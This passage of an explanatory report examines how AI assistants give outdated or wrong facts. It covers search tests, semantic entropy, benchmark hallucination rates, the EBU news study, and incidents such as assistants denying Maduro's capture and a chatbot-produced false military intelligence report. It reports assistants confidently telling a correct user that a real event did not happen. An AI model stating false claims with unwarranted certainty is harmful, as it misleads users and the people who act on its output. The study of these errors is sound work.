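| News of late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 20.5% | 60.5% |
| Changing facts | GPT-5.4 | 48.6% | 70.1% |
| Changing facts | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.0% | 64.6% |
| Changing facts | Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.4% | 49.3% |

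Neither test gives a good estimate of how often an assistant with search would name the wrong commander. The news questions have fixed answers, so a model can't confuse a former answer with the current one. The questions about changing facts are unusually hard, much harder than a question about who holds a public office. Nearly half come from *SealQA* (2025), which revised each question until leading models consistently failed it.

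The choice of search tool can matter as much as the choice of model. In the news test, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 74% to 90% with OpenAI's search service, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 82% to 40% with Anthropic's. The researchers could not control how many searches these services made. GPT-5.4 got 48.6% of the questions about changing facts right without searching. Its accuracy rose to 70.1% with OpenAI's search, but fell to 41.0% with a service called Tavily and 36.1% with DuckDuckGo.

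Longer reasoning helped some models and not others. With search and a high reasoning setting, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 44.4% to 70.1%, while Claude Opus 4.6's stayed at about 50%. This fits *SealQA*'s finding that extra computation during answering often brings no reliable gain.

To find out where searches failed, Hu and colleagues first checked whether the results contained the information needed for the answer. They then ran the model again with only the pages that contained it. If the model succeeded, they put the other pages back to see whether these had misled it. In most of the failures they reviewed, the model had found the right page but drew the wrong answer from what it had. For GPT-5.4, 88.9% of the failures involved an error after retrieval and 27.8% involved a bad query or missing pages, with some involving both. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 100% and 23.1%.

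The answer keys had gone out of date too. Hu and colleagues found that 76% of the errors in them arose because the correct answer had since changed. A test that still listed Haugh as the right answer would mark "General Rudd" wrong.

### Pages that disagree

Outdated pages were a serious problem for models of early 2025. In *HoH* (2025), a test with 96,124 questions, adding outdated documents to current ones reduced the performance of mainstream models by at least 20%. One of its examples pairs a question about the US president with retrieved passages that name a previous president.

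Hu and colleagues found a smaller effect in newer models. They gave each model the correct pages for a question along with misleading ones. Some of the misleading pages were outdated, and others covered a similar topic but did not answer the question. Many in this second group were newer than the correct page. The researchers also made unreliable pages by putting new dates on old pages and by changing the names in correct ones.

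| Pages given to the model | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct pages only | 70.8% | 70.1% |
| Plus outdated pages | 64.6% | 63.9% |
| Plus outdated and off-topic pages | 55.6% | 61.8% |
| Plus redated and falsified pages as well | 43.1% | 43.1% |
| The same, with web addresses hidden | 34.0% | 34.7% |

Outdated pages alone lowered each model's score by only about six percentage points, probably because choosing the newest page is usually enough to avoid them. But that rule fails when a newer page is about something else. Otto's October 2026 article on Nakasone's views is newer than any report of Rudd's appointment, and an extract from it might leave out the word "former". A recent report about the acting national cyber director is also closely related to the question but contains the wrong name.

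The models relied heavily on dates and addresses. When the researchers swapped the dates of correct and outdated pages without changing the text, accuracy fell by 7.3 points. Swapping the web addresses of correct and unreliable pages reduced accuracy by 23.6 points. The made-up addresses were often obviously unreliable, such as "totally-real-news.info", so the 23.6-point drop may overstate how much a model depends on addresses when they are all plausible. The Air Force's page about Haugh has a trustworthy address and genuine but outdated text.

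### Pages that contradict learned facts

A page can also contradict what the model learned in training. Researchers call this a context-memory conflict, to distinguish it from a conflict between two pages. The trials described here did not test such conflicts directly, but some of their results suggest that the model usually follows the page. GPT-4's training data mostly ended in 2021, so it must have learned outdated answers to many of Vu and colleagues' questions, yet it answered most of them correctly when it had search results.

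A model can also repeat an error from a retrieved page even when it has learned the correct answer. This may be why GPT-5.4 did worse with DuckDuckGo than without search, though difficulty using an unfamiliar search tool could also explain the drop.

Learned facts still have some influence, since the small model nanochat did better on common facts even when it was given the answer. For Cyber Command, an outdated page would be most dangerous to a model that had learned the same outdated name. If a model trained on text about Haugh retrieves the Air Force biography, the page matches its training, and no conflict prompts a second search.

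### Semantic entropy

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Oxford published semantic entropy, the measure of disagreement between a model's repeated answers, in *Nature* in 2024. Their research group, OATML, points out in the post *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) that people now use "hallucination" for almost every kind of mistake, and that these mistakes may have different mechanisms. Semantic entropy is meant to detect confabulations, which are made-up answers that can change from one attempt to the next.

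Software first samples several answers, say ten, at a temperature above zero. It then puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, so "General Nakasone" and "Paul Nakasone heads the command" count as one answer. In the simplest version, the semantic entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*

where *p* is the share of the answers in each group and Σ means the sum over all groups. The unit is the nat, because the formula uses the natural logarithm. Suppose that six answers name Nakasone, three name Haugh and one names Hartman. Then

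*H* = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

| Ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| Ten different names | 2.30 nats |
| Six Nakasone, three Haugh, one Hartman | 0.90 nats |
| Ten Nakasone | 0 |
| Ten Rudd | 0 |

Grouping is essential because the software would otherwise treat every wording as a separate answer. Ten differently worded sentences naming Nakasone would then score 2.30, the same as ten different names.

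A high score is a sign that the model is guessing. But ten wrong answers that agree with each other get the same score as ten matching right ones, so the method catches scattered errors but misses systematic ones. Farquhar acknowledged this in the University of Oxford's announcement (2024): "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." He added that the most dangerous failures are confident and systematic.

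The crude model in the worked example falls between these cases. Its semantic entropy over many samples is 0.58 nats at a temperature of 1 and 0.12 at a temperature of 0.5. Lowering the temperature raises the chance that ten samples all name Nakasone, which gives a score of zero, from 15% to 78%. The model's score improves although its answers are slightly worse.

In Obeso and colleagues' later comparison, simple probes of the model's internal activity detected errors better than semantic entropy in all four tests. Semantic entropy needs no access to the model's internal numbers, but it needs several answers to each question, which takes more computation. The Decoder's *Researchers develop low-cost method to detect AI hallucinations* describes a version from Oxford, called semantic entropy probes, that takes less computation. Its estimate of semantic entropy would still be low for a name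 that the model always repeats.

### Asking how sure the model is

A user can ask the model how confident it is. In a study published in 2025, psychologists at Carnegie Mellon University gave people and four chatbots tasks including trivia questions, predictions of American football results and a drawing game. Bittel reports in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* that both people and chatbots tended to overestimate beforehand how well they would do. Afterwards, people lowered their estimates, but the chatbots if anything became more overconfident.

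Google's Gemini had the worst result. It predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches but identified an average of 0.93, and afterwards estimated that it had identified 14.4. ChatGPT-4 identified 12.5, about as many as the human participants. Anthropic's Sonnet was generally less overconfident than the others.

The researchers collected their data over two years, so some of the models were already old when the study appeared. Asking for a total score also differs from asking about a single answer. Danny Oppenheimer, one of the researchers, expected that a chatbot asked for the population of London would search the web and be perfectly calibrated. The study deliberately included tasks where looking up the answer would not help.

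Trent Cash, who led the study, still recommends asking a chatbot how confident it is, because he considers low reported confidence a good sign that an answer is unreliable. High confidence is much less informative, especially when the question is about an office whose holder has changed. Elbadry and colleagues found that common confidence measures were close to useless for identifying facts that had changed since training.

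### Having a model check the answer

Checking an answer with the same model or another works best when the checker has reliable text to compare it with. Vu and colleagues built an automatic grader that compared answers with a list of correct ones, and it agreed with human graders about 96% of the time. Because the grader had the correct answers, this result doesn't show how well a model would check answers without them.

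Zhang and colleagues tried a harder check while preparing their news questions. They had GPT-5.1 write each question and answer from a group of articles, then work out the answer again from the same articles. If the two answers disagreed, they discarded the question. In another pass, GPT-5.1 checked each question against their guidelines. A human reviewer still rejected about 15% of the questions that passed every automatic check. Some of these were ambiguous or otherwise unsuitable, so the share with wrong answers may have been much smaller.

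A model can also check the retrieved pages before it answers. Hu and colleagues had a reasoning model judge whether each page was relevant, met the conditions in the question and seemed reliable, and discard those that failed. This raised GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy from 43.1% to 57.6% when the pages included redated and falsified ones with visible addresses. When only outdated pages were added, its accuracy fell slightly, from 64.6% to 62.5%. The filter may sometimes have discarded pages the model needed. Qwen3.8-27B gained even more from filtering out unreliable pages. For a third model, GLM-4.7-Flash, the paper gives two conflicting figures, one a gain and the other a large loss.

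Telling weaker models to check a question's assumptions can make them less accurate on ordinary questions. When Vu and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to check whether each question contained a valid assumption, its accuracy rose from 36.3% to 59.7% on questions with false assumptions but fell from 62.5% to 27.1% on ordinary questions. GPT-4's accuracy on ordinary questions fell by only about three points.

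A checker without search might confirm a wrong answer about who heads Cyber Command if it learned from text similar to the answering model's. A checker that opened the NSA's biography of Rudd could compare the name there with the one in the answer, which is much easier than judging the answer from memory.

### What a user can do

The most useful step is to turn search on. It raised accuracy for every model in both 2026 trials with newer models, at least with the researchers' standard search tools. The user should also check that the assistant searched, because it may answer from its parameters even when search is available. Adding "search the web" to the question is an easy way to prompt a search.

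The user can then ask for a source and for the date the commander took office, which is more useful than the page's date because an old claim can appear on a new page. The user can easily check "Rudd, since 20 March 2026" against a source that names someone else, whereas "Rudd is the current commander" could have been written long ago. Researchers have not tested this exact request, but Hu and colleagues' results show how much models depend on dates when sources disagree.

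Finally, the user should open the source, because the model may have relied on a short extract. Words such as "former", "acting" and "nominee" can change the answer, and the date may be at the bottom of the page, as it is in the Air Force's biography of Haugh. Here, the NSA's biography of Rudd is the best page to open because it gives his post and start date. If another page names Haugh, the user can compare his start date, February 2024, with Rudd's to see who took the post more recently.

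When an assistant can't search, users have reason to distrust an answer that changes when they repeat the question or that comes with low stated confidence. They still have to look up a name that the assistant gives confidently every time, because it can also be wrong.

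## Error rates and incidents in systems people use

Most published error rates for leading models come from tests without search, in which the model can answer only from its parameters. An assistant that searches the web should usually do better. News organisations have also tested assistants as ordinary people use them, and journalists have reported individual failures.

### Independent tests without search

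Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their developers, runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version has 3,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. The model being tested has no search or other tools. A second model grades each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so declining to answer neither raises nor lowers it.

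The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread:

incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

This formula leaves out correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, not how often its answers are wrong.

On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* in November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate. The remaining figures in the table are calculated. For example, Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, so it must have answered 22% of the questions incorrectly. The limits for Opus 5.5 and Argon are based on their absence from some of the top-three lists.

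| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Partial or not attempted | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | at most 66% | at most 18% | at least 16% | at most 53% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | about 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | at most 48% | 2% to 4% | about half or more | 4% | at most 46 |

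For every 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gave about nine more right answers and 17 more wrong answers than Carbon. Fable 5.1 is the better choice only if a right answer does at least nearly twice as much good as a wrong answer does harm. Argon rarely gave a false answer, but it gave only a partial answer or none on about half or more of the questions.

A model that knows very little can also have a low hallucination rate. On the older version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* test, the lowest rate was 1%, from a tiny model called MiniCPM5-1B. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%.

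The rate can even rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and declines 40. Its hallucination rate is 10 out of 50, or 20%. If it then learns the answers to 30 of the questions it declined, it still gives 10 wrong answers, but its rate rises to 10 out of 20, or 50%.

On the older version, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%. The newsletter writer Zieminski had to explain to readers that this did not mean 86% of all its answers were wrong. The rate covers only the questions a model did not answer correctly, so GPT-5.5 was wrong on about 37% of all questions, for a net score of 20. In *Bigger models are not the way*, the blogger arrowtsx (2026) compared the 86% with 28% for GLM-5.2, an open model from China, and concluded that GPT-5.5 hallucinates three times as much. That ratio holds only for the questions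 each model did not answer correctly. If GLM-5.2 got 30% of all questions right (an invented figure), it was wrong on about 20% of them, and GPT-5.5 made less than twice as many errors.

Scores have risen quickly since the test came out in November 2025, when Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship of September 2026, later led the same version with 44. Artificial Analysis then removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so Carbon's 54 is not directly comparable with Astra's 44. Astra is not in the top three on any of the new version's three measures.

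The company's overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, now weights accuracy on this test at 10% and avoiding hallucination at 5%. Kalai and colleagues had argued that penalties for errors would have little effect unless mainstream rankings included them, and this is a modest step in that direction.

The results are less informative about the Cyber Command question. Artificial Analysis asks each question once, so its scores mix systematic errors with scattered ones. It breaks the scores down by subject but not by whether the answer has recently changed. A model that declines to answer when it is unsure can have a low hallucination rate and still confidently name Nakasone as the head of Cyber Command.

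### Developers' own figures

Developers report factual errors in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and risks. In April 2026 Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview without search on 100Q-Hard, its own set of difficult questions. According to hugobowne's summary in *Honesty & Hallucinations*, the model got 60.1% right and was unsure on 12.9%, which leaves 27% wrong. The older Claude Opus 4.6 got 41% right. Anthropic calculates a net score by subtracting wrong answers from right ones, which gives Mythos Preview about 33. It also reported results on SimpleQA Verified, a corrected version of OpenAI's SimpleQA.

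For Claude Opus 4.7, released the same month, Anthropic used four factual tests and counted correct answers, incorrect answers and abstentions separately. CCStartup (2026), which described the results, could not verify them independently. The article also covers separate "honesty" tests, including MASK, which checks whether a model will contradict its own stated belief when a user or a hidden instruction pushes it to. A model that had wrongly learned that Nakasone heads US Cyber Command would do well on MASK if it kept to that belief under pressure.

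A developer's error rate also depends on whether it counts errors per claim or per answer. Zieminski notes that, according to OpenAI, individual claims by GPT-5.5 were right more often than those of an earlier model. But if each claim were right 98% of the time and errors were independent, about a third of answers containing 20 claims would include at least one error. This effect is smaller for a short reply that names only the commander than for a biography of him.

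Google's benchmark for factual accuracy has separate tests with and without search. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives results for models that are now about a year old:

| Model | Accuracy on questions without search | Accuracy on the search test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% | 73.2% |

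The models differed much less on the search test. Search probably made up for some of what Claude lacked, but the comparison is loose because the tests were different. The 30.6% accuracy might reflect many wrong answers or many abstentions, and we can't tell which from accuracy alone.

Gemini 3 Pro's overall score of 68.8% is an average of four tests, including one on describing images, where the model scored only 46.1%. A model can also miss a point without stating anything false. The score therefore doesn't support Hacks/Hackers' conclusion that the best AI gets facts wrong about a third of the time.

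After these tests, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Fable 5.2 has a stated knowledge cutoff of June 2026, three months after Rudd took command, so it could have learned his name in training.

### The broadcasters' study of news answers

In 2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity on the news. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports that 22 broadcasters in 18 countries took part, working in 14 languages. They asked common questions such as "What is the Ukraine minerals deal?", according to the German broadcaster DW, which was one of them. Journalists then judged about 3,000 answers, using the method of an earlier BBC study.

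They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The Sofia Globe's *AI assistants misrepresent news content 45% of the time* reports that 31% of the answers had missing, misleading or incorrect source attribution, and 20% had major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information. These shares add up to 51%, which is 6 points more than the 45% total, so at least 6% of the answers had both kinds of problem. When minor problems are included, 81% of the answers had at least one, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

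The 45% is therefore not a rate of false answers, since it could include an answer that named the right commander but credited the wrong website. The 20% is more relevant to the Cyber Command question, but it combines outdated facts with invented ones, which have different causes and remedies.

Gemini raised the overall rate considerably, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing, which the journalists faulted in 72%. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35% for all significant problems and 17% for sourcing. Assistants had improved since the BBC's study of February 2025, in which 51% of answers had significant problems. ASIS International puts the comparable later figure at 37%.

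The journalists knew the news they were judging, but their employers had an interest in the result. The EBU wants publishers to have more control over how assistants use their content, and EBU (2025) describes a campaign to get regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity. That interest is no reason to dismiss the findings, but they would be more convincing if the graders didn't have it.

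The EBU was also looking for a way to continue the research on a rolling basis. Its published percentages describe the assistants as they were in 2025. All four companies have since changed their products, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often the assistants fail now.

### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

In January 2026 the United States captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Brian Barrett, the executive editor of WIRED, asked several assistants about it after news organisations had reported it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes the results in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and suggested that sensational headlines or misinformation on social media could have caused the confusion. Perplexity answered that no credible reporting supported the question and that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025". Claude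 and Google's assistant did not make this mistake.

The quotations don't show why ChatGPT and Perplexity answered incorrectly. Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, explains that a model is tied to the time of its training. This explains why the two assistants answered that Maduro was in office, but not why others answered correctly, since no company's training data could have included the capture. Claude and Google's assistant probably answered correctly because they searched and used what they found. ChatGPT and Perplexity may not have searched, may have received results from before the capture, or may have received the right results and disregarded them. An outsider would need their search records to know which happened.

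When Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours later, the error was gone. He thinks OpenAI had patched it by hand, but offers no direct evidence. The error would also have disappeared if the search results had by then included the news.

As in the Cyber Command example, the assistants gave an outdated fact about who held an office and sounded certain, but the causes overlap only partly. A model trained after March 2026 may have learned both Nakasone's name and Rudd's and favour the more common one. In January, however, no model had any training text about Maduro's capture, so old data are enough to explain the outdated fact without frequency bias.

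Barrett's question also mentioned the capture, which the assistants rejected as false, whereas a question about who commands US Cyber Command contains no new fact to reject. Developers train and test models to correct mistaken users, and this may have made the error about the capture worse. A recent event and a false rumour can look alike to a model whose training data covers neither, and the model would then tend to correct a user who was right.

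Perplexity correctly stated that Maduro was president "as of late 2025", but its answer used this as evidence against something that happened in January 2026. Including a date helps only if the answer also allows for changes since then.

### The Chinese cargo ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated in the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. The intelligence report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

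According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, an analyst at a special operations command used a chatbot to examine intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which officers treated like any other.

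Four people told CNN that the military had moved towards intercepting the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely, found that AI had helped produce it and discovered the mistake. They called off the boarding, and the ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

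All four sources are unnamed, and neither the Pentagon nor the command in Hawaii that supplied the information answered CNN's request for comment. The later articles repeat CNN's account without independently confirming it, and some exaggerate it. The headline of TechRadar's *It almost started a war* refers to nuclear arms on board, whereas CNN described components. One of CNN's sources claimed that the false report "almost started a war", but that is an opinion about what might have happened if a boarding had taken place.

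CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. TechRadar says it is also unclear which checks the report went through before it reached the people preparing the operation, and whether the analyst knew the chatbot had introduced an error. Without the prompt, the documents and the chatbot's reply, outsiders cannot tell whether the chatbot misread a word in the manifest, joined two unrelated records, or invented the connection.

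If CNN's account is right, the chatbot's conclusion was a hallucination, but it resembles the Cyber Command error much less than the Maduro case does. The chatbot was interpreting documents, while a model that names Nakasone is recalling a fact from training. Frequency bias could have contributed, since public text about Iran and suspicious cargo often concerns nuclear material, but no evidence shows that it did.

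The two errors are more alike in how they mislead people. An answer naming the wrong commander reads just like a correct one, and because the ship report used a standard format, readers couldn't tell that a chatbot had written its conclusion. Officials found the error by checking the underlying information, and a user would find out that Nakasone had left in the same way. The Maritime Executive reports that, according to CNN's sources, comparable errors had happened before and the military had no common guidelines for catching them.

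### The missing rate for ordinary use

Test writers need questions that some models get wrong, or every model would get the same score. When Artificial Analysis removed the easy questions from AA-Omniscience, most models' scores fell although the models had not changed. Carbon's 5% and Fable 5.1's 22% are therefore shares of a difficult set of questions. Ordinary questions are probably easier on average, but many are vague or concern something that changed last week, and a test with fixed answers can't easily include such questions. The EBU's questions were closer to everyday use, but they covered only news, and the broadcasters chose them.

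Incident reports alone can't establish an error rate, because they don't show how many prompts a system answered. According to TechRadar, more than 1.3 million users of GenAI.mil, the US military's own platform, entered tens of millions of prompts in five months. If there were 20 million prompts, an error rate of one in 10,000 would mean 2,000 false answers, and a rate of one in a million would mean 20. Either rate could lead to a single press story, so the ship case wouldn't show which is closer to the truth even if the analyst was using GenAI.mil, which nobody has established.

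Journalists also hear mostly about errors that someone noticed. Barrett recognised ChatGPT's mistake because he already knew that Maduro had been captured, and the officials reviewed the ship report because they were about to send people aboard. A student who copies "General Nakasone" into an essay may never discover the error. Outdated names are probably under-reported because they belong to people who once held the post, which makes the mistake harder to notice.

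To measure the error rate in ordinary use, researchers would need a random sample of real conversations and people to check the claims against dated sources. They would have to record whether the assistant had searched, and count wrong answers and abstentions separately. They would also need a separate count for facts that had recently changed, because the overall error rate could be low even if answers about new office holders were often wrong. Developers hold the conversations, so outside researchers would need their cooperation, or volunteers willing to share their own conversations.
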